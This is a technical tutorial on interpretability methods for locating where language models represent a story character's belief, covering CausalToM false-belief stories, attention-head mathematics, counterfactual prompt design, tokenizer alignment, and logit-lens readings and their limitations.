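# Finding which token positions carry a character's belief in a language model: logit-lens and attention analysis

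## The question, the story and the parts of the model

Large language models can read a short story and answer questions about what its characters believe. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, want to know where in the model such an answer comes from. The model processes the story's words through a stack of layers, so researchers need to find both the word and the layer where the relevant information is located.

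The running example comes from CausalToM, a set of short stories that Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) built for *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob takes an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, and then Carla takes an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The prompt ends with the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" followed by "Answer:". The correct next word is "beer".

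A list of rules comes before the story. Under these rules, a character has a belief about a container only after filling it or watching someone fill it, and the model should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief. The right answer to a question about Bob and the cup is therefore "unknown", even though the story states that the cup holds coffee. A second version of the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his, which changes the right answer about Bob and the cup to "coffee".

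"Belief" here means what the model attributes to Bob, as its answers show. The experiments do not depend on whether the model itself has beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) looks for the same kind of information and explicitly takes no position on when an internal state would count as a belief. The term "belief state" in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* is unrelated. It refers to an optimal predictor's probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that generates its data.

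These are the places in the prompt where the information behind "beer" might plausibly sit:

| Position | In the running story | Why it is a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Character | "Bob" and "Carla" in the story | Identifies who acted |
| Object | "bottle" and "cup" in the story | Identifies which container |
| State token | "beer" and "coffee" | Names the contents |
| Visibility sentence | "Bob can observe Carla's actions" (second version only) | Connects one character to the other's action |
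| Queried character | "Bob" in the question | Fixes whose belief is at issue |
| Queried object | "bottle" in the question | Fixes which container is at issue |
| Final position | The colon after "Answer" | The model predicts the answer from here |

### The false-belief task

The story is based on an experiment in developmental psychology. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about Maxi, whose chocolate is moved from one cupboard to another while he is away. The better-known Sally-Anne version followed in 1985. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished Sally's outdated belief from what the child knows to be true. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states theory of mind.

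The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation that Michal Kosinski published in 2024. An assistant wrote forty new false-belief tasks by hand so that the model could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. The review also describes Tomer Ullman's reply, which changed a standard task where a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, which removes the false belief, but GPT-3.5 often failed to account for this change. Both models are now old, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models match human performance on many theory-of-mind tests and still make mistakes after simple changes to the format.

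A right answer is therefore weak evidence about how the model arrived at it. In the running question, Bob is correct about the bottle, so a model that ignored Bob and looked up the bottle's contents would also answer "beer". Only the question about the cup, where Bob's knowledge doesn't match the story's facts, can distinguish such a model from one that tracks Bob's beliefs.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

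Before a language model processes the story, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Each token occupies one position in the sequence. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector already at the position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), whose *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* sets out the whole architecture, the vector $x_i^{l}$ at position $i$ after layer $l$ comes about in two steps:

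$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The feed-forward block (FFN) works on one position at a time. Only the attention block moves information between positions, so any information about Bob in the stream at "beer" must have come through an attention head.

A token's vector may well hold something about Bob. The vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and the token's own embedding usually takes up a small part of that space. Elhage and colleagues point out that the rest is free for other uses, and that what a layer writes into one subspace (a set of directions within the vector) stays there unless a later layer removes it. The token at a position is therefore a poor guide to what the vector there contains. The vector at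 "beer" starts out representing the word "beer", but forty layers later it may also record who poured the beer and into what.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each attention head, each feed-forward block and the original embedding (ignoring a normalisation step before the unembedding). The logit lens applies the unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer or another position.

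### The causal mask

In these models, an attention head at position $i$ can read only from positions up to and including $i$, because a causal mask blocks all later ones. This rules out many possible answers before any experiment begins.

In the running story, both mentions of "Bob" and the first mention of "bottle" come before "beer". The model processes those positions without access to that word, so no layer there can contain the information that the drink is beer. The earliest position that can hold the full combination of Bob, bottle and beer is "beer" itself.

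The question comes after the story, so the residual stream at each story token, such as "beer", is the same whether the question is about Bob or Carla, the bottle or the cup. The model therefore has to select the one relevant belief at the question or at the final position. Similarly, the visibility sentence comes after both actions and cannot alter the vectors at "beer" or "coffee", so its effect on Bob's knowledge must enter the computation at that sentence or later.

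### One attention head

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. A head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Let $x_i$ stand for the residual stream at position $i$ as the head receives it, which in current models means after a normalisation step. The head computes a query at the reading position and a key and a value at every position it may read from:

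$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The dot product of query and key measures how well the two match. Dividing by the square root of $d_h$, the number of dimensions in the head, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax converts them into attention weights, which are shares that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

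The condition $m \le i$ is the causal mask. Finally the head averages the value vectors in these proportions and maps the result back to the full width of the stream:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Suppose a head at the final position could read only from "beer" and "coffee", with made-up scaled scores of 3 and 1. Its weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12, so it would add 0.88 times the value vector at "beer" plus 0.12 times the value vector at "coffee" to the final position. These weights don't show what the value vectors contain. The one at "beer" could encode the word, who poured the drink, or something of no use to the answer.

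Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it takes from them. They worked this out on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, but the formulas for a single head are the same in large models.

An ordering ID is a component of the residual stream that marks an entity as the first or second of its kind, regardless of its name. Bob has the first character ID and Carla has the second. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) introduced the idea, and Prakash and colleagues apply it to characters, objects and state tokens.

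### Three senses in which a position carries a belief

The claim that the position of "beer" carries Bob's belief could mean three things. It could mean that the belief is decodable there, meaning that an observer given only the vector at that position could work out what the model attributes to Bob. The logit lens and trained classifiers (probes) test this. It could mean that later positions attend there when the model computes its answer, which attention weights show. Or it could mean that the position has a causal effect, so that changing its vector changes the answer. Interventions test this by overwriting or blocking part of the computation. A positive result in one of these senses does not guarantee the others.

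A network can represent information that its later computations don't use, even when a probe can decode it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) demonstrate it clearly in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was (on the harder versions of the task, its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth), but deleting the directions the probe had found did not lower the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a randomly chosen attention link lowered it by 0.014.

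The evidence is less clear-cut than those figures suggest, because further tests showed that the decodable directions do play some part in computing where the head attends. The models also had only two layers with one head each, which makes them far too small to follow a story. Still, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for True/False judgements, where many of the features that a probe relied on were not the ones that changed the model's output.

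A model can also use information that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, a probe recovered the count only poorly from the positions that show an object. But when the researchers copied the vector at such a position from a picture of two objects into a run on a picture of one, the model's count changed from one to two. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the same positions with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the vectors no longer had any effect, so a researcher relying only on a probe would have picked the wrong layers.

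Attention weights can also mislead. Each position adds its value vector, multiplied by its attention weight, to the head's output, so a position can receive most of the attention and still add very little if its value vector is small.

A clear causal effect does not show what the position contributes. Prakash and colleagues ran a version of the story in which David takes Bob's place while the question still asks about Bob, so the model answers "unknown". They then replaced the vectors at David's name with those at Bob's name from a run in which the story does feature Bob, and the answer changed to "beer". Because of the causal mask, the vectors at the name cannot contain anything about beer, which comes later in the story. They identify a character, and the model finds the drink elsewhere. Hu and colleagues would call this causal relevance without an established causal role.

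A swap that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Later parts of a network can partly compensate for damage to an earlier part, as Hu and colleagues note, and some information may have an effect only in combination with other information. Prakash and colleagues found such a combination with the second version of the restaurant story in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They replaced vectors from a run in which a character could not see the other's actions with vectors from a run in which she could. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the vectors at the visibility sentence alone left the answer at "unknown", and so did replacing those at the question and answer positions alone. Replacing both sets together changed the answer.

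## Writing stories that isolate a character's belief

To test whether the vector at "beer" carries information about Bob, researchers copy it into the model's run on a second story, called the counterfactual, and see whether the answer changes. If the two stories differ only in who poured the beer, that difference is the likely explanation for a changed answer. If they also differ in the container and the length of the sentence, those differences could explain it too.

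Most existing theory-of-mind tests do not allow such clean edits. Prakash and colleagues found that a single change can ruin the plot of a story in BigToM, a benchmark of everyday belief stories. In one story, opening a gate releases floodwater, and if the gate stays closed, the rest of the story no longer makes sense. They wrote CausalToM so that its stories would stay coherent when they changed any character, object or drink.

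### Choosing a model

A model that cannot do the task is a poor place to look for the mechanism behind it. Prakash and colleagues therefore tested fifteen open-weight models on CausalToM, in ten runs of 100 stories each, and analysed the three that scored above 80 per cent both with and without visibility sentences. These are the average scores of nine of the fifteen, as proportions of correct answers:

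| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.349 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.722 | 0.310 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.948 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 0.865 | 0.433 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.962 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B-Instruct | 0.527 | 0.388 |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 0.814 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.952 | 0.923 |
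| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 0.883 | 0.970 |

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct does far better than the larger Gemma model, so size alone does not reliably predict performance. Instruction tuning, which further trains a base model to follow requests, more than doubles Qwen2.5-14B's score on stories with visibility sentences.

A high score also depends on the prompt. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which one character moves an object that another has put away. The model was right 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two locations. The prompts included no list of rules, and the model had to complete a sentence instead of answering a question. Researchers should therefore measure accuracy on the exact prompts they plan to analyse.

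### Templates and pairs

CausalToM has four templates, one without visibility sentences and three with them. Each has slots for two characters, two objects and two states, which Prakash and colleagues filled from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states. Pairing each character with each object gives four possible questions, and without visibility sentences the right answer to two of them is "unknown".

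Every story describes the containers as "opaque", so no character can learn what is inside by looking. The rules at the top of the prompt require the model to name only the contents, never a character or container, so the token after "Answer:" should be a drink or "unknown" rather than the start of a sentence such as "Bob believes".

For each experiment the researchers sampled 80 pairs of stories. The type of pair depends on what they want to find:

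| What the counterfactual changes | What the pair can locate |
|---|---|
| A character's name, so that the person in the question does appear in the story | Information about who acted |
| The order of the two story sentences, with the same names, objects and drinks | Information about which drink came first |
| The visibility sentence, from "cannot observe" to "can observe" | Information about what a character saw |
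| The order of the characters and objects, together with new drinks | Whether a vector holds the answer word or only its place in the order |

The last type changes both the order of the characters and their drinks. Suppose the original question is about Carla and the cup, so the answer is "coffee", the second drink in the story. In the counterfactual, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researcher copies the vector at the final position from the counterfactual run into the original run. If the vector holds the answer word, the model should answer "tea". If it holds only the instruction to fetch the first drink, the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. If it holds neither, the answer should stay "coffee". The counterfactual needs new drinks so that "tea" could not have come from the original story. Prakash and colleagues obtained both changed answers,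 at different layers.

### Aligning the tokens

A swap only makes sense if the copied vector comes from the matching place in the other story. Changing a name can shift the positions, because a tokenizer keeps some names whole and splits others. "Bob" occurs twice before "beer" in the running story. If the name that replaces it takes two tokens, "beer" moves two places along in the counterfactual, and a script that copies by position number will overwrite the vector at "beer" with the one at "it". The answer may well change, but the result won't show the effect of swapping the "beer" vectors.

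The simplest way to align the two prompts is to run every candidate name, object and drink through the model's tokenizer and keep only those that take one token in the sentence, including the space before the word. The prompts then have the same length, and each position has the same role in both. Two-token names can also work if both prompts use them. Visibility sentences need the same check, since "can" and "cannot" match in length only if the tokenizer treats each as one token.

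When the original and counterfactual stories order their sentences differently, the script has to match positions by role. In their sentence-order experiment, Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at the counterfactual's second drink to the original's first drink, and the vector at the counterfactual's first drink to the original's second. Each pair of positions held the same word, so the vectors could differ only in what the model had added to that word.

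The causal mask allows a quick test of the alignment. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the two prompts should produce identical vectors, apart from rounding errors, before the first token that differs. If the vectors differ before that token by more than rounding error, something is wrong with the prompts or the script.

Answers should also be single tokens, because the model predicts one token at a time and the logit lens scores tokens individually. If the tokenizer split "lemonade" into "lemon" and "ade", a high score for "lemon" might not identify the drink. In BigToM, answers such as "almond milk" and "oat milk" also spread the state over several positions, so there is no single state token to examine.

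Researchers who must use answers longer than one token can still compare them. Trott and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, also corrected for the chance that the tokens are only the beginning of a longer word. These methods work for measuring accuracy, but they don't provide a single token to follow in a positional analysis.

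### Keeping only correct answers

Prakash and colleagues ran their experiments on stories that the model answered correctly. This is sensible, because a swap that replaces one wrong answer with another is hard to interpret. But the experiments explain only how the model gets answers right. Its mistakes could come from the same mechanism retrieving the wrong drink or from a different process.

How much this matters depends on the model's accuracy. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the selection removes about 5 stories in 100 without visibility sentences and 8 with them, so the remaining stories are close to the full set. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it would remove about 65 without visibility sentences and 91 with them. The model might have reached the right word in many of the remaining stories by a guess or a shortcut, and analyzing them could give clear results that describe the shortcut.

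Even a strong model's correct answers are not all equally good evidence that it tracks a character's belief. As with Bob and the bottle, a model that ignored the character and looked up the container would be right whenever the answer is a drink. Without visibility sentences, the answer is a drink for two of the four questions, so this shortcut can't explain a score of 0.952 on the whole set if the four questions are about equally common. But an experiment that uses only questions with a drink as the answer, such as the one with reordered sentences, can't rule out the shortcut. To do that, researchers need pairs in which changing only the character changes the right answer from "unknown" to a drink.

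### Two shortcuts in the order and number of values

Steele and colleagues wrote their stories so that two simple shortcuts would fail. In their selective-visibility stories, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints the cup red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model should complete "Carol thinks the cup is" with "blue".

If Carol always saw whoever painted last, a model could answer every story correctly by repeating the last colour mentioned. Steele and colleagues therefore randomised the order of the painters independently of which one Carol saw. They also reported the order gap, the difference in accuracy between stories where the painter she saw acted last and stories where that painter acted first. A model that always repeated the last colour would score 1 when she saw the last painter and 0 when she saw the first, giving an average of 0.5 and an order gap of 1.

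Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.87 over 200 stories, but its order gap, the difference in accuracy between the two orders, was 0.28. If both orders were equally common, it was nearly perfect in one and right only about 73 per cent of the time in the other. The three models with 7 billion parameters solved the task in either order.

In a positional analysis, presenting the colours in a fixed order is a worse problem than an inflated score. If the believed colour always comes last, an attention head that reads the most recent colour will look like one that locates the character's belief, and no intervention on those stories can distinguish them.

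The other shortcut is to copy the only value available. A model can complete "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is" without tracking who Anna is. Steele and colleagues measured the effect on a harder task, which tests second-order belief (one character's belief about another's). For example, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to identify what Anna thinks Ben thinks. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.28 on these items, where picking at random between the two colours would have given 0.50. It scored 0.94 on a version with only one colour. Steele and colleagues attribute the lower score to the model's tendency to name the true colour.

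CausalToM partly protects against both shortcuts. Every story contains two drinks, and when a story has no visibility sentences, the last drink is the right answer to only one of the four questions.

Worked examples in the prompt can reintroduce a shortcut. Steele and colleagues needed such examples to get base models to answer questions about belief and reality. They wrote the examples with different verbs and sentence patterns from the test stories, so that a rule for copying from a particular clause would not carry over. The 3-billion-parameter model still picked up a strategy that depended on clause order.

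### Familiar test wording

A model may also have learned the usual answer to a well-known type of story. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5. In the standard version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and John returns. GPT-3.5 correctly gave "basket" a 98 per cent probability as the place where John thinks the cat is.

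Ullman then changed the story in four ways. He made the containers transparent, put the cat on top of them instead of inside, had Mark phone John about the move, or asked where Mark thinks the cat is. Each change should make the new location the right answer, but GPT-3.5 gave the old one a probability of between 94 and 99 per cent, even when the question was about Mark, who had moved the cat himself. Four changes to the popcorn story had similar effects. When Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the misleading label herself, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 87 per cent as what she believed was in the bag.

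One of Ullman's corrections suggests that an extra space can change a model's answer, which matters when preparing paired prompts. An earlier version of his paper reported a wrong answer from the model that seems to have come from an accidental double space in the prompt. With a single space, the model's preferred answer changed from "chocolate" to "popcorn".

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its failures are weak evidence about current models, but the problem for positional analysis remains. Suppose a swap at "basket" changes the answer in the standard cat story. The position might matter because John last saw the cat in the basket, or because the model has learned that the first container is the answer in such stories. The question about Mark separates these explanations, since a model that tracks his belief would answer "box" and one that follows the learned pattern would answer "basket".

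But an altered story can be difficult for reasons other than belief. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 fourteen stories with transparent containers, and it was right about 20 per cent of the time. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference. Accuracy rose to about 90 per cent when they added that the character looks at the container and recognises what is inside.

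The extra words also put more distance between the label and the question, so Pi and colleagues wrote a control of about the same length in which the character recognises what the label says. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on this control, so most of the improvement came from stating that the character recognised the contents. If a story leaves that step out, a swap could fail because the model didn't infer what the character saw, just as easily as because it doesn't represent the character's belief. CausalToM avoids much of this problem by stating who can observe whom.

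Trott and colleagues ran a much broader test of 41 open-weight models on 192 passages. The passages come from 12 stories, each in 16 versions that vary four things: whether the character sees the move, whether the final sentence uses a verb like "thinks" or one like "looks for", which location is mentioned first, and which is mentioned last. Each passage mentions each location exactly twice. After correction for multiple tests, only 14 models responded reliably to what the character knew. The best model scored 74.5 per cent and the average was 56.4 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for human readers.

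In most of these models, the character's knowledge had no reliable effect, so there was nothing to trace to a token position. This is a strong reason to screen models first, although a different prompt might have brought out more ability.

The verb also matters. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models on the same passages and found that "thinks" improved accuracy when the character had missed the move but reduced accuracy when the character had seen it. They suggest that people often use "thinks" when a belief differs from the facts, and that models have learned this association.

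The vector at "thinks" could therefore push the answer towards the old location without containing anything about this particular character. In false-belief stories alone, that would look like belief tracking. Researchers also need matching stories in which the character sees the move, and both stories in a pair should use the same verb. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also searched the training data of the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models and confirmed that the passages were not in it, which is possible only when developers publish the data.

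### Checklist

Before looking inside the model, a researcher can check the following:

- The model scores well on these exact prompts, including the questions whose answer is "unknown".
- The story states what each character saw or did, unless the experiment is about that inference.
- Each pair changes one factor, or changes several so that rival explanations predict different answers.
- Every name, object and state has the same number of tokens in both versions, and the spacing is identical.
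- A list records the position of each character, object, state and question word, so that swaps match by role.
- Each answer is one token, and no other candidate answer begins with that token.
- Every story contains at least two possible values, in an order that is independent of the right answer.
- The results show accuracy separately for each order.
- The set includes true beliefs as well as false ones, with the same verb in the question.
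- At least one version departs from the standard test so that the familiar answer is wrong.
- The researcher records how many stories the model got wrong and keeps them for a separate analysis.

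## Reading each position with the logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about GPT-2. The method decodes a model's intermediate vectors with the model's own unembedding. In GPT-2, the early layers sometimes decoded to nonsense and sometimes to words of roughly the right kind. Later layers gave better guesses, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

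For the residual stream $x_i^{l}$ at position $i$ after layer $l$, the lens is

$$\text{lens}(x_i^{l}) = W_U\,\text{norm}(x_i^{l})$$

Here "norm" is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The final vector is the vector at layer $l$ plus everything that later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive the formula by setting those additions to zero, so a reading is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

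The logit lens requires no training. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies it to transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, and treats a high score as a sign that the vector already lines up with the model's output words. The study uses interventions to test separately whether later layers use that information.

### Building the grid

The usual display is a grid with one row per layer and one column per position. For a belief question, a researcher can build it as follows:

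1. Run the model once on the prompt and save the residual stream at every position after every layer.
2. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to each saved vector.
3. Take the logits of two words, the state that the character believes in and the actual state.
4. Subtract the second logit from the first and enter the result in the cell for that layer and position.
5. Check that the last layer at the final position reproduces the model's real logits. If it doesn't, the script may have left out the normalisation or applied it twice.
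6. Repeat this for every story and average the cells by role, so that, for example, the first state token always falls in the same column.

In Ullman's standard cat story, John believes the cat is in the basket, but it is in the box. The grid shows the logit for "basket" minus the logit for "box", so positive values match John's belief and negative values match the cat's actual location. In the restaurant story, the question about Bob and the cup compares "unknown" with "coffee". The question about the bottle doesn't separate belief from reality, so comparing "beer" with "coffee" shows only whether the right drink has the higher logit.

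The two words must be in the form the model would output, because "Beer", "beer" and "beer" with a space in front are usually different tokens. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tracked "yes" and "no" through the layers of Llama and Qwen models by adding up the probabilities of all such variants of each word, including the Chinese equivalents for Qwen.

### Why the difference is better than the top word

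Many published grids show only the most probable word in each cell. nostalgebraist calls this view "reductive" because it discards nearly all of the distribution. "Basket" might rise from rank 5,000 to rank 5 over twenty layers without appearing in the grid. When researchers know which word to expect, they can track that word's probability instead. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) did this for a chained calculation, recording the probability of the correct intermediate value at a chosen layer and position.

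Following one word's probability has a weakness too, since it falls whenever an unrelated word gains. The difference avoids this. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, so the total cancels:

$$\log p(\text{basket}) - \log p(\text{box}) = \text{logit}(\text{basket}) - \text{logit}(\text{box})$$

The difference also reduces the grid to one direction in the residual stream. In models such as Llama, the final normalisation divides the vector by its root-mean-square size $r(x)$ and multiplies each dimension by a learned number, which the diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ collects. If $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding for word $w$, each cell contains

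$$\Delta_i^{l} = \frac{(u_{\text{believed}} - u_{\text{actual}})\cdot \Gamma x_i^{l}}{r(x_i^{l})}$$

Subtraction doesn't remove every bias. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens systematically favours some vocabulary items. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word frequencies differed from those of the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, while the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits. If a layer favours "beer" over "coffee" in every story, the difference between the two words' scores will include that preference.

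Swapping the drinks in the story can separate the two effects. Suppose the "beer" logit minus the "coffee" logit in one cell is +2 when Bob pours beer and +1 when he pours coffee. The layer then has a constant offset of 1.5 toward "beer", and the story moves the value by only 0.5 in either direction. A researcher who used only the first story would overestimate the story's effect by a factor of four.

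A difference of zero is also ambiguous, because both words could have low logits or both could have high ones. Keeping each word's logit or rank alongside the grid helps distinguish the two cases.

### The contribution of one head from one position

The grid shows how much the stream favours a word, but not which part of the model is responsible. Direct logit attribution applies the same projection to the output of a single component. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes it for one layer or one attention head.

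An attention head's output is a sum over source positions, with a term $a_{ij} W_O v_j$ for each. The method can therefore go one step further and give the direct contribution of one source position to the difference:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,(u_{\text{believed}} - u_{\text{actual}})\cdot \Gamma W_O v_j}{r}$$

where $r$ is the size of the final stream at position $i$, measured once and then held fixed.

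In the earlier example, the head at the final position gives "beer" a weight of 0.88 and "coffee" a weight of 0.12. If, before weighting, the value vector at "beer" would raise the logit of "beer" relative to "coffee" by 2, and the one at "coffee" would lower it by 1.5, the weighted contributions are 1.76 and −0.18. Nearly all of this head's direct support for "beer" then comes from the position of "beer".

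The calculation covers only the direct path from the head to the output. A head might instead write something that changes where a later head attends. The first head could then determine the answer even though its direct contribution is close to zero.

### What a reading means at each position

Training pushes the vector at each position towards the next token in the text. This makes the same score mean different things in different columns of the grid. Here are four positions in the restaurant prompt:

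| Position | Next token in the prompt | What a high score for "beer" could mean |
|---|---|---|
| "with", just before "beer" | "beer" | A guess from the sentence so far |
| "beer" | Punctuation | Some of the input word remains in the vector |
| "bottle" in the question | "contains" | The drink has reached this position, or the model associates bottles with beer |
| Colon after "Answer" | The answer | The model is moving towards the answer "beer" |

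*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) decoded the vectors of a spoken-language model while a user was talking. At the user's word "their", the middle layers decoded to "own" and "pro", and the next word was "pros". At the following "and", they decoded to "con" and "cons". These readings are predictions of what the user will say next, and a text model can produce similar ones at positions in a story.

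The vector at "beer" may therefore encode the drink even if the logit lens doesn't rank it near the top. In GPT-2's later layers, nostalgebraist often found input words at ranks in the hundreds or thousands, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Words at those ranks are far too low to appear in a grid of top words, but they still rank much higher than most of the vocabulary. The model preserved some words much better than others, and the rare word "plasma" was a striking case.

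Belrose and colleagues found the opposite pattern in BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the lens's top word was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. A bright cell for "beer" in the "beer" column could then be an echo of the input and not show any connection with Bob. Repeated words can inflate readings elsewhere too.

The final position is easier to interpret because the next token there is the answer. If the model has to retrieve the answer from the story, it should appear late. In nostalgebraist's "plasma" example, the text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma" and stopped just before the second "plasma". GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but the word appeared only in the very last layers. So if the answer is missing halfway up the final column, the model may still have done much of the computation needed to produce it.

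### A reference that is not yet a word

An invented example shows how this can happen. The residual stream has three dimensions, and we ignore normalisation for now. The unembedding direction is (1, 0, 0) for "beer" and (0, 1, 0) for "coffee". At a middle layer, the final position holds the vector (0.2, 0.2, 3).

Both drinks have a logit of 0.2, so the lens shows a tie. The third coordinate is by far the largest number in the vector, but it doesn't affect either logit. Suppose it works as an ordering ID, with 3 standing for the first drink in the story and −3 for the second.

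A later attention head can use that coordinate as its query. If the key at "beer" is +1 and the key at "coffee" is −1, the scores are 3 and −3, and the softmax gives "beer" more than 99 per cent of the attention. The head copies the word's direction from that position into the stream, which becomes roughly (1.2, 0.2, 3). The lens now scores "beer" 1 higher than "coffee". If the third coordinate had been −3, the head would have copied the direction for "coffee" instead, but the lens would have shown the same tie before the head acted.

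A better decoder would not solve this problem. If the story mentioned tea first instead of beer, the third coordinate would still be 3, but the right word would be "tea". A fixed map from vectors to words can't turn the same number into "beer" for one story and "tea" for another, because the missing information is at a different position. A trained probe could recognise the coordinate as "first" or "second", but only if someone trained it to predict the order instead of the drink.

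Prakash and colleagues provide a real example in their experiments, which copied vectors between reordered stories. At some layers, the copied vector made the model choose a drink by the order in which it was mentioned. A logit-lens reading at those layers could show nothing meaningful even though the vector determines the answer.

### Where the readings go wrong

The lens assumes that a middle layer stores "beer" along the same direction that the output uses for it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding. Earlier layers can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. nostalgebraist made a similar point with a hypothetical model that does exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates the whole vector at every layer, which would make its lens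 readings meaningless.

Real models fall between these cases. Each layer adds to the existing vector, which tends to preserve the directions, but they still drift. Belrose and colleagues measured how the dimensions of the residual stream vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, and found that the pattern changed steadily with depth. In their GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, used only the last ten layers because early readings are unreliable. A blank lower half of a grid is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

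Normalisation can also change the readings. In the three-coordinate example, the stream (1.2, 0.2, 3) has a root-mean-square size of about 1.87, so the normalised difference between the drinks is about 0.5. If a later layer erases the third coordinate because the model no longer uses it, the size drops to about 0.70 and the difference rises to about 1.4. The preference for "beer" then appears to have nearly tripled, even though no layer has added anything about beer.

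This matters because a few dimensions in real models have very large values. In Pythia 12B, for example, layer 4 introduces two that dominate the others. Dividing by the vector's size never changes the sign of the difference, so the sign is safer to compare between layers than the magnitude.

Words of several tokens create a different problem, because a vector that represents "black coffee" can at best give a high score to "black", which is also the first token of "black hole". For each name, *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies models that give in to a majority, took the best rank among the first tokens of the name's content words and discarded tokens that two of the names shared.

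According to *PatchLens* (2026), later layers may also overwrite the top word at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never ranks high. Suppose one attention head adds 2 to the logit difference between "beer" and "coffee", and a later feed-forward block subtracts 2. At the layers between them, the logit-lens grid shows a clear preference for "beer", and direct logit attribution gives the head a contribution of +2, but the head and the block together leave the answer unchanged.

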